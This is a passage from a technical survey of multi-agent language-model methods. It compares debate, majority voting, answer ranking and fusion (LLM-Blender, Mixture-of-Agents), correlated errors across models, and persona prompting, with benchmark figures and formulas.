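Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives an average accuracy of exactly 60% per agent, but only 66.7% for the vote. The agents still draw their new answers separately, but they now base them on the same evidence, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads all five at once. A second round lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.2%. In this model, debate doesn't change the average agent's accuracy and makes the team's slightly worse.

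The paper also contains a guarantee for voting, which is less useful at this scale. It applies only when the number of agents N exceeds K/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and its nearest rival. Here K is 2 and Δ is 0.2, so the guarantee needs more than 50 agents and is silent about five. An appendix adds a bound for teams of any size whose members are right more than half the time:

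P(vote correct) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

For five agents that are each correct 60% of the time, the bound guarantees a majority-vote accuracy of at least 9.5%, while the true figure is 68.3%. These bounds therefore add little to the case for voting in small teams, which rests on the measured scores and the exact arithmetic.

### What the counting model leaves out

The agents in this model count answers and cannot judge reasons, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess each add 1 to the same entry. Under that rule, the neutrality result is close to an assumption, because the agents' replies carry no information beyond their answers. The theorem shows that exchanging answers among identical agents doesn't help on average, but it leaves open whether exchanging arguments does. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, build on the same model and name this as one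 of its limitations.

To test the theorem on real debates, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy in each round. On several benchmarks it stayed flat, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's agents, for example, stayed at about 80% on professional medicine over five rounds. But on formal logic they fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and on arithmetic they scored only 54.0% in the first round of debate, compared with 81.4% for a single agent. These losses are too large to fit the theorem, so reading the other agents' responses seems to have reduced accuracy on these tasks.

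Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that, unlike the martingale result, favors debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two results together. The theorem treats each reply as a clue to a hidden concept that determines the answer. If at least one first reply fits the true concept better than it fits any other, agents that update correctly on that clue become more likely to answer correctly. Under some further conditions, the debate beats the initial vote.

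The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a reply conveys. Hu and colleagues assume that a good reply stands out from the rest, whereas in the counting model it is one more vote. Deciding which assumption fits real agents requires counting how often they change their answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

### Giving up a right answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied these changes in teams of three. They combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral 7B in ten ways, and compared each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate. On CommonsenseQA, all ten teams lost accuracy, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. Seven teams lost accuracy on MMLU and four on GSM8K.

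The largest loss was in a team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, where debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote on MMLU from 40.0% to 28.0%. But another mixed team, with one agent of each kind, improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same benchmark. The smallest changes are within the standard errors, which are mostly around 2 points.

Overall, more agents changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues suspected that the models favored agreement over accuracy, so they tried telling the models that they would be rewarded for each correct answer and not for agreeing. Changes from right to wrong didn't become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

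An agent may also change its answer just because the system asks it to think again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the influence of other agents. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three separate conditions. In one it only reconsidered its own answer, in another it saw the others' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasoning.

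In 37% of cases, the agent changed its answer with no information about the other agents. In the 3,277 cases where it kept its answer, it switched to another agent's answer 29.3% of the time when shown the others' answers without their reasoning. The last row below covers agents that kept their answers in both of those conditions and changed them only when they saw the reasoning.

| What preceded the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
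|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing others' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing others' reasoning too | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The last row is most relevant to the gap in the counting model. Arguments led agents to change their answers when seeing answers alone had not, but the changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected, a difference small enough to be chance.

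Counts alone understate how well the agents responded to the bare answers, because a wrong agent can adopt a right answer only if a peer offers one. Of the agents that were right and had kept their answer when alone, 20.1% gave it up for a wrong one. Of those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer, 37.9% switched to the right answer. Right agents tended to have more peers who agreed with them, which made them less likely to switch. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for that, the rates were 24.4% and 33.1%. The agents still favoured right answers, but 891 of the 1,811 wrong agents had no correct peer to follow.

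That lean didn't improve the team's final answers. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after seeing full reasoning. But a vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% in both conditions, because exchanging reasoning corrected 107 team answers and made another 107 wrong, compared with reconsidering alone. Both conditions beat the initial vote, which scored 76.2%, but debate used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

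How easily agents change their answers depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Hao and colleagues also showed the models a wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible argument for it, on questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to sway. All three models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came with an argument. The rate rose from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek, and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen.

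Some of this pressure may come from the text itself rather than from a sense of facing a group. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares repeating a wrong answer with attributing it to several speakers. Six repetitions changed the model's answer 74.7% of the time, and six distinct speakers did so 62.7% of the time. Models' confidence in their original answer barely predicted which answers would change. When they did switch, the probability they gave the new answer rose from 0.06 to 0.92. A vote weighted by confidence after the discussion would therefore do little to filter out these errors.

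### Large gains on logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues report much larger gains from debate on their logic puzzles, where agents can check a proposed solution against the rules. Each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents must work out everyone's role from the characters' statements. Three agents first propose complete solutions, then revise their own labels as they discuss each character. Finally, they vote on each character separately, and GPT-5 breaks any ties.

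On puzzles with four characters, the team's accuracy rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. The average agent's accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1%, whereas it would not be expected to change if it followed a martingale.

However, the initial vote is a weak baseline, since on the four-character puzzles it did only half as well as the average agent. One likely reason is that voting on each character separately can combine parts of different solutions into one that breaks the rules. A vote between complete solutions might have started much higher. The agents also reconsidered the puzzle once per character during the debate, and no condition let them do so alone. Since reconsidering alone matched debate in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the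 exchange.

The study is more informative about what distinguishes good debates from bad ones. In a regression on 745 puzzles, the strongest predictor of final accuracy was the agents' accuracy before the debate. Adding a fourth agent also helped, as did starting without a clear majority. Neither a second pass through the characters nor the order of discussion made a significant difference.

Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. GPT-5-mini did so only 30.0% of the time when it began in a wrong majority. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the arguments. Agents that followed the highly rated ones were right over 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. Part of that difference may reflect ability, since an agent that can solve the puzzle can also recognise a good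 argument about it.

### Repairs that favour right answers

If debate moves agents neither towards nor away from the right answer on average, a designer can try to bias it towards the right answer. Choi and colleagues first measured how much a perfect bias would help. In their oracle variant, an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of fully connected debate, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, above the 76.9% from a majority vote. The method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, but it shows that agents often find right answers and then abandon them.

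Two practical variants use the previous round's majority in place of the answer key. In the Conformist version, an agent that agreed with the majority keeps its answer. In the Follower version, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer and otherwise answers afresh. Over five rounds, the two variants averaged 75.2% and 75.8%. Both improved on ordinary debate at every length tested, but their averages never reached that of the initial vote. Both rules tie the debate more closely to a vote, so it is unsurprising that they mostly recover what a vote already gives. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) describes a softer version, which puts the last majority answer at the top of each agent's prompt.

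#### Varied first answers and trained confidence

Zhu and colleagues change both which answers enter the debate and how much each one counts. They sample ten first answers and keep five, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one Qwen agent started with the right answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. But wrong answers also take up more of the debate, so the agents have to be good at picking the right one. With varied first answers as the only change, debate scored about 2 points below the ordinary vote on the full MMLU exam for both Qwen and Llama.

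The other change trains agents to attach a confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer, and to use the others' confidence when they revise. In the example of five agents with belief (3, 2), suppose that three are right with confidence 0.8 and two are wrong with confidence 0.5. If each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, the new belief is (3 + 2.4, 2 + 1.0), and each agent is right 64.3% of the time, compared with 60% under plain counting. Zhu and colleagues prove that this rule raises expected accuracy, provided that more confident answers are more often right. Ordinary models meet this condition poorly once they have given way to pressure, which is why the method includes training.

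With both changes, debate beat the initial vote on every benchmark for both models, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the full method also trained the agents and made about 30 calls per question, while the vote used five answers from a model without this training.

#### Training agents to compare solutions

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing judgement of reasons to the counting model. After reading the others, each agent also makes a private critique, which adds to its belief. If the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does, accuracy drifts upwards. Suppose an agent's belief has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, and three of five answers are right. If the critique adds a weight of 1, with 0.8 of it on the right answer, the agent's new belief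 in the right answer is (3 + 3 + 0.8)/11, or 61.8%, up from 60%.

The gain shrinks with each round because the same critique counts for less as evidence accumulates. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective team size of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between agents. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. These two effects would explain why debates often improve early and then get worse.

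One method strengthens the critique by training a model on its own disagreements. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem, and the system puts two with different final answers into a new prompt. The model then tries the problem again with both in view and earns a reward only for a correct answer.

On four sets of competition problems, five agents running Qwen3-8B with ordinary reasoning training scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a round of debate. With the new training, they scored 56.7% by voting and 61.6% after debate, a gain of 4.9 points. Debate used twice as many calls as the vote. On MATH-500, the same trained model scored 88.4% by voting over four answers, slightly above its 88.2% with a five-agent debate. The advantage of debate came from the harder sets, where first answers were more often wrong.

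#### Debating only when unsure

Yoa and colleagues take the two theorems as a reason to debate selectively. One agent, the leader, first answers alone, and the system checks the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. If they indicate confidence, the system returns that answer. Otherwise the leader consults a critic and revises its answer, and it consults more agents only if it is still unsure.

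The table shows results on MATH-500 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Selective debate | 87.2% | 1,100 |

Selective debate beat the vote by only four questions in 500, but it used about a fifth as many tokens. Ordinary debate sometimes beat the vote too. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on the hardest MATH problems, it scored 86.4% to the vote's 84.7%, but used about two and a half times as many tokens. Selective debate can also be combined with voting. When Yoa and colleagues ran it five times per question on MATH-500 and took the majority answer, accuracy rose to 88.0%, using roughly as many tokens as the vote among seven ordinary answers.

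## Ranking and fusing the answers of several models

A system that has five cover letters or five translations of a poem can't combine them by majority vote. It can select one, or it can fuse them by having a model read them all and write a new one. Fusion can produce a better text than any in the pool, which selection can't, but it can also make a good answer worse.

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, both ranked and fused answers. Their system sent each request to 11 open models of the time, such as Vicuna and Open Assistant. A small model called PairRanker ranked the answers, and a second one, GenFuser, wrote a new answer from the top three. They combined models because none dominated the others. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21.22% of 5,000 requests.

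### Comparing two answers at a time

Earlier rankers scored each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues thought this would miss small differences between good answers, so PairRanker reads the request together with two candidates, i and j, and gives each a score, sᵢ and sⱼ. During training there is also a reference answer, and an automatic similarity measure determines which candidate is closer to it. The training loss for the pair is

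L = −zᵢ log σ(sᵢ) − zⱼ log σ(sⱼ).

Here zᵢ is 1 and zⱼ is 0 if candidate i is the closer one, and the reverse if j is. The function σ maps a score into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the better candidate gets a low score. For example, it is 0.13 when that candidate scores 2 and 2.13 when it scores −2. As printed, the formula omits the losing candidate's score, so a ranker could minimize the loss by scoring everything highly. Jiang and colleagues describe the loss as binary cross-entropy, whose full form also penalizes a high score for the losing candidate.

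In use, PairRanker compares every pair in both orders, because the order can change the result. Each comparison fills one cell of a matrix, M(i, j) = sᵢ − sⱼ, which expresses its confidence that i is better than j. With N candidates this takes N(N − 1) runs, or 110 for 11 models. Jiang and colleagues tried three rules for getting from comparisons to a winner:

- MaxLogits adds up the margins. Candidate i scores the sum of M(i, j) − M(j, i) over all the other candidates j.
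- MaxWins counts victories and ignores their size. It needs the full matrix too.
- The single-pass rule puts the candidates in random order, compares the current favourite with the next one, and keeps the winner. That takes N − 1 comparisons, or 10 for 11 models. Reading each pair in both orders doubles the number of runs to 20.

The rules can disagree when the preferences run in a circle, as in this matrix for three candidates.

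| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.6 | – | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.5 | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in either reading order. MaxWins gives each candidate two wins, so all three tie. MaxLogits gives A a score of (1.0 + 0.6) + (−0.2 − 0.4) = 1.0, B a score of −0.3 and C a score of −0.7. A wins because it beat B clearly and lost to C narrowly. When the wins form a circle like this, the single-pass rule picks whichever candidate enters last. If the order is A, B, C, it picks C, which MaxLogits ranks last.

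Such cases made little difference in practice. When Jiang and colleagues used PairRanker to choose among news summaries, MaxLogits scored 47.39 on a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, and the other two rules each scored 47.29. The single pass gave almost the same quality with far fewer comparisons.

### Writing a new answer from the top three

GenFuser, a model with 3 billion parameters, takes the request followed by the three top-ranked candidates. Jiang and colleagues trained it to produce the reference answer from this input. For training and testing, they built MixInstruct, a collection of 110,000 requests with reference answers and the 11 models' responses. ChatGPT judged the answers to the 5,000 test requests in pairs, and the number of wins determined each answer's rank.

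| Method | Average rank | In the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the 11 models | 6.14 | 29.05% |
| Vicuna | 4.13 | 52.88% |
| Open Assistant | 3.90 | 51.98% |
| PairRanker's first choice | 3.20 | 65.12% |
| PairRanker and GenFuser | 3.01 | 68.59% |

Most of the improvement in average rank came from selection. But PairRanker's choice was at least as good as Open Assistant's answer on only 57.79% of requests, while Vicuna's answer was at least as good as Open Assistant's on 64.77%. Adding GenFuser raised PairRanker's figure to 77.72%.

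The judging may have favoured GenFuser. ChatGPT had the reference answer when it compared candidates, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the references in the collection. GenFuser had learned to imitate those references, so part of its advantage may come from resembling ChatGPT's style. The models in the pool are also long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

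### Layers of proposers

By 2024, general-purpose models could fuse answers without special training. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges them in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, answer the request independently. Each model in the next layer reads the request and all those answers, then writes its own. A single aggregator in the last layer writes the final response. The prompt includes an instruction to synthesize the answers and a warning that some may be wrong.

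The main version of Mixture-of-Agents used six open models in three layers, for a total of 13 calls. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4-based judge to compare a system's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's answers, and corrects for length. Mixture-of-Agents won 65.1% of these comparisons, while GPT-4o won 57.5%. A two-layer version with seven calls won 61.3%. WizardLM, the best of the six models, won 51.3% on its own.

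In one example, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". WizardLM's answer included its 12 weeks at the top of the US chart, and Llama 3's described it as a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana. The aggregator put both facts into its answer. The judge gave that answer a preference score of 0.99, compared with 0.35 for the aggregator model's original answer. WizardLM's answer had also scored 0.99, so selecting the best original answer would have done as well.

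Wang and colleagues also had the aggregator pick one of the six answers instead of writing a new one, which did clearly worse. Scores depended heavily on the choice of aggregator. With the same six proposers, the two-layer team scored 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as aggregator and 41.5% with dbrx-instruct. WizardLM was a good proposer, but the team scored only 52.9% with it as aggregator.

To test whether variety among the proposers helped, Wang and colleagues replaced the six models with six samples from one model. The score fell from 61.3% to 56.7%, and they concluded that different models contribute more. But the single model appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, which also scored 56.7% in a separate comparison of proposers. In that comparison, WizardLM scored 63.8% as the only proposer, more than the mixture of six.

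### One good model, sampled repeatedly

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested a version of Mixture-of-Agents called Self-MoA, which keeps the aggregator and the prompt but takes all the proposals from the strongest model. With six samples from WizardLM, it won 65.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 59.1% for the two-layer mixture of six models. Both versions take seven calls.

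Li and colleagues then chose three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six proposals on MMLU, MATH and CRUX, a test where the model must predict the input or output of a short program. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Specialist" is the best of the three models on each test, and the second row shows the best mixture for each test separately.

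| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, one answer | 66.16 | 49.51 | 69.57 |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Six samples from the specialist, general model aggregates | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| Six samples from the specialist, specialist aggregates | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

Self-MoA beat every mixture on every test, although on MMLU the margin was only 0.11 points. On MATH, using the general model to fuse answers gave a worse result than a single answer from the specialist. Even with the specialist as aggregator, sampling six answers and fusing them added only 0.23 points.

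This comparison also assumes that someone knows in advance which model suits the task. Li and colleagues dropped that assumption by averaging scores over the three tests and using the code model, which had the best average, for all the proposals. It scored 59.69%, while two mixtures of the code and mathematics models scored 59.86% and 60.04%. These gains of 0.17 and 0.35 points are usually cited as the cases where mixing does better.

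### Average quality against diversity

Li and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. Adding a different model makes the proposals more varied, but if it is weaker it also lowers their average quality. They measured about 70 sets of proposals on each test, varying the mixture and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They then fitted

t = α × q + β × d + γ.

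Here t is the accuracy of the fused answers, q is the proposers' average accuracy, and d is the diversity of their outputs, expressed as an effective number of distinct answers. Both q and d are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients are comparable.

| Test | Quality, α | Diversity, β | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 |

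Diversity helped on all three tests, but quality helped more. On CRUX, a mixture whose quality is one standard deviation lower needs 3.2 standard deviations more diversity to perform equally well. The fit explains roughly 70% to 80% of the variation, so this ratio is approximate.

If quality matters more, mixing models should help when they are about equally good. The evidence only partly supports this. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. Combining three proposals from each gave 70.73%, which beat six from Qwen (69.01%) but not six from Llama (71.27%). In another test, Li and colleagues fused 30 samples from Qwen and then added a second model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2%, while adding a model 5% weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5%.

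*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. Chen formed all 455 teams of three from 15 models and had each team take a majority vote. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the team's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a set of easier tests, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, teams of three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average, and the gain was positive in all 60 random splits of the data. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

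### Different models, the same mistakes

Mixing models helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected at random.

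Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Choosing only strong models, which the trade-off above favours, therefore tends to produce more shared errors.

Voting is less accurate when models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models answer a question with four options, and only one model is right. If the other two choose different wrong answers, there is a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the right answer a third of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer, the right answer loses. The vote is therefore right 22% of the time if the two models pick their wrong answers at random, but only 13% of the time with the 60% match rate.

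Shared errors remain a problem when a model is the judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. A judge choosing between candidate answers may likewise favour errors it shares.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, since the vote also gave weaker models equal weight. Without an answer key, a user may not know which model is best.

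At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This may overstate the group's knowledge, because some right answers to multiple-choice questions will be lucky guesses. Fifteen agents guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### How much a selector can gain

No selector can pick a correct answer when every model is wrong. Chen calls the share of such questions β. The accuracy of any vote, judge or other selector is therefore at most 1 − β, and its gain over the best single model is at most 1 − β minus that model's accuracy.

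| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one right | All wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

When Chen removed the options from 79 of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and asked for free responses, all the models failed on the same 10. With the options, each question had been answered correctly by at least one model. Guessing therefore accounts for some of the apparent room for improvement on multiple-choice tests.

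Designers often judge a pool by the correlation between pairs of models, but Chen proves that these correlations don't determine β. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair errs independently, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. If the number of wrong models is even on every question, all three never fail together, but if it is odd on every question, they fail together on a quarter of the questions.

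Choosing the best model for each question is also hard. Chen tested four routers, which choose a model from the question alone, before any model has answered. On a pool where perfect choices would have gained 4.4 points, the best router captured about 9% of that gain, and the result was compatible with no gain. A router based on GPT-5-mini chose the same model for every question. A ranker such as PairRanker has more information because it reads the answers, but every model has to answer first.

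### Selection against fusion

Fusion can produce a better answer than a perfect selector. *Cost-Pragmatic Quality Gating and Selection-Fusion Multi-Model Combiners for BioASQ* (2026), a paper on biomedical questions, separates two gains. Selection lift is the gap between the best single model and a perfect selector. Fusion lift is the gap between that perfect selector and the fused answer, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose a question asks for four genes, and one model names the first three while another names the last two. Merging the lists gives all four, which no selector could do. A careless merger can also drop a correct gene or add a wrong one.

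Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, found that selection won by a wide margin. They gave 42 tasks, including coding, fiction and policy analysis, to Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either a panel of three other models selected one answer, the three agents voted for the best one, or Claude Sonnet fused all three answers. Judges compared each result with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The panel that made the selections also did the main scoring, so the researchers repeated the scoring with two independent judges.

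| Team and method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, panel selects | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three different models, agents vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, panel selects | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Three different models, Claude Sonnet fuses | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Selection still ranked above fusion, but the gap shrank from 63 points to 30. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the model that wrote the fused answers. That model was Claude Sonnet, while the baseline came from Claude Opus, a more capable model of the same family. Wang and colleagues had already found a 20-point difference between aggregators given the same proposals, so this test can't separate the effect of fusing from the effect of using a weaker model to fuse.

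Maryanskyy and colleagues also give a condition for when a mixed team beats copies of the best model. Let M be the average quality of the team's candidates and O the average quality of the best candidate for each task. A selector of skill s, from 0 for random choice to 1 for perfect choice, produces quality sO + (1 − s)M. Mixing pays if s is greater than

s* = (μ − M) / (O − M),

where μ is the quality of the best model. If μ is 70, M is 60 and O is 80, the selector has to close more than half the gap between an average candidate and the best one. The formula assumes that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose from. That matched this experiment, where independent judges couldn't tell three Claude Opus answers apart, but it may not hold for models whose samples vary more.

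Replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate under panel selection to 92.9%, or 72.6% with independent judges. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, it would suggest that a weak member does less harm under selection, where the panel can ignore its answer, than under fusion.

An earlier study, *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D’souza and colleagues, 2025), favoured fusion. It took five samples from one model and either had a trained scoring model select one or had Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, fuse them. When Command A fused its own samples on open-ended requests, its win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.8 points higher than with selection. Fusion did better in 9 of 11 languages and worse in Chinese and Arabic.

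In translation, the fused text beat the selected one in every language tested. In German, Russian and Chinese it also beat the best of the five samples, scored against the reference translation, so the fusion lift was positive. Translations suit fusion because each sentence can come from a different draft. Khairi and colleagues say fusion is weak on tightly constrained mathematics, which fits the tiny gain on MATH that Li and colleagues found.

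The two studies differ in their tasks, selectors and fuser strength, so they don't show which method is better in general. The Khairi experiment used a fuser at least as large as the model that wrote the samples, and compared it with a single scoring model rather than a panel of three judges.

### What the aggregator does with the candidates

In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) held the aggregator fixed and varied its input on 200 questions from FRAMES, which require facts from several documents. The aggregator scored 46.5% without candidate answers. Kim then gave it one candidate answer, the same answer three times, or answers from three different models, and ran this comparison with a weaker and a stronger group of models.

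| Candidates | One answer | Same answer three times | Three models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 45.2% | 38.8% | 41.5% |
| Stronger models | 55.3% | 58.7% | 62.0% |

The aggregator scored 5 points lower with three weak candidates than it did alone, and 15.5 points higher with three strong ones. The stronger group also had much more room to reason, so the difference isn't due to the models alone. It's also unclear from the 62.0% whether fusion beat the strongest candidate, because the baseline is the aggregator's own answer.

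Repetition changed the results even though it added no information. Showing the model a weak answer three times instead of once lowered the score by 6.3 points, and showing it a strong one three times raised it by 3.3. The measured value of diversity so depends on the baseline used for comparison. With the weaker models, three different answers led to a score 3.7 points lower than one answer did, but 2.7 points higher than one answer repeated three times. Reporting only the second comparison would make diversity look helpful, even though the extra answers lowered the score.

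An aggregator that sees only answers also can't use the material they were based on. In a related test on FRAMES, the aggregator scored 65.6% with the source documents alone, 47.2% with the candidates' answers alone, and 65.7% with both. On MultiHopRAG, which also requires combining documents, adding the answers to the documents lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 80.7%.

Because aggregators handle their input answers so differently, the best proposers for one may not suit another. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) therefore selects proposers by how well they complement both each other and the model that combines their answers. The paper constructs a case in which neither the most accurate proposers nor the most diverse ones form the best team, even with an ideal aggregator.

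## Personas simulated by one model or assigned to several

A persona is an identity, such as "doctor" or "sceptic", written into a prompt to change what a model contributes. Designers can have a single agent write for all the personas or give each persona to a separate agent.

### One model writes every part

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, call their version Solo Performance Prompting. The prompt tells the model to choose participants and have them work together, then gives two worked examples. In one, an assistant and a maths expert solve a number puzzle. In the other, a larger group writes a poem, and one of its members is a ten-year-old child who represents the audience. The same prompt serves for every task, and the model then takes these steps:

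1. It names the participants, who always include a leader called "AI Assistant".
2. Each participant offers knowledge or advice from its own field.
3. The leader writes a draft.
4. The others criticise the draft and the leader revises it, until all of them are satisfied.

One task called for a story involving the Legend of Zelda games, the Harry Potter films and the albums of the singer Jay Chou. The story had to include the last song on Chou's second album. GPT-4 created a "Jay Chou Fan" persona, which named the song, "An Jing" ("Silence"), before the leader began to write, and later checked that it was in the draft. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 left out required information and got facts wrong. The persona had no access to outside sources, so GPT-4 must already have been able to produce the title.

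Wang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task with an early version of GPT-4. In the writing task, the model wrote a story that had to contain the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score was the share of correct answers that appeared in the text. In Codenames, the model gave a one-word hint for a set of target words, then tried to pick them out of a longer list using only the hint. In the logic puzzles, the model had to work out who lives in which house. All scores are percentages.

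| Method | Story, five questions | Story, ten questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| One revision, no personas | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

On the logic puzzles, chain of thought alone gave about three quarters of the improvement. On the stories, revising without personas didn't help, so extra revision is unlikely to explain the gain. But that baseline began with a finished story, whereas the personas gathered facts before the leader wrote anything. A closer comparison would have been to prompt GPT-4, without personas, to answer the trivia questions first and then write the story. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the Jay Chou fan helped or whether writing the title down first was enough.

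A variant that kept the discussion and revision but allowed only an "AI Assistant" and an "Expert" comes closer to isolating the effect of the personas. It scored lower on all three tasks, and in one example the "Expert" missed answers that a "Film Expert" and a "Sports Enthusiast" had supplied. However, this variant sometimes stopped before giving a final answer, which may explain some of the gap. Adding a detailed profile for each persona did not improve scores further.

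The method didn't help the weaker GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13b. Wang and colleagues compare this to human development, in which children begin pretend play only at about two or three. Llama2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if a user were supposed to reply.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) later tested Solo Performance Prompting with a small model, Qwen-3 8B, and found little benefit in programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Solo Performance Prompting solved 84.7% and chain of thought solved 83.5%, a difference of about two tasks. Solo Performance Prompting produced roughly eleven times as much output.

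### One conversation or separate agents

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* also tests whether one conversation can replace a team of agents that all run on the same model. At each step, the system appends the next agent's instructions to the conversation, and the model replies in that role. The paper proves that this produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would if both versions see the same history at every step and sample replies in the same way, and if tools return predictable results. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, since the model receives the same input either way.

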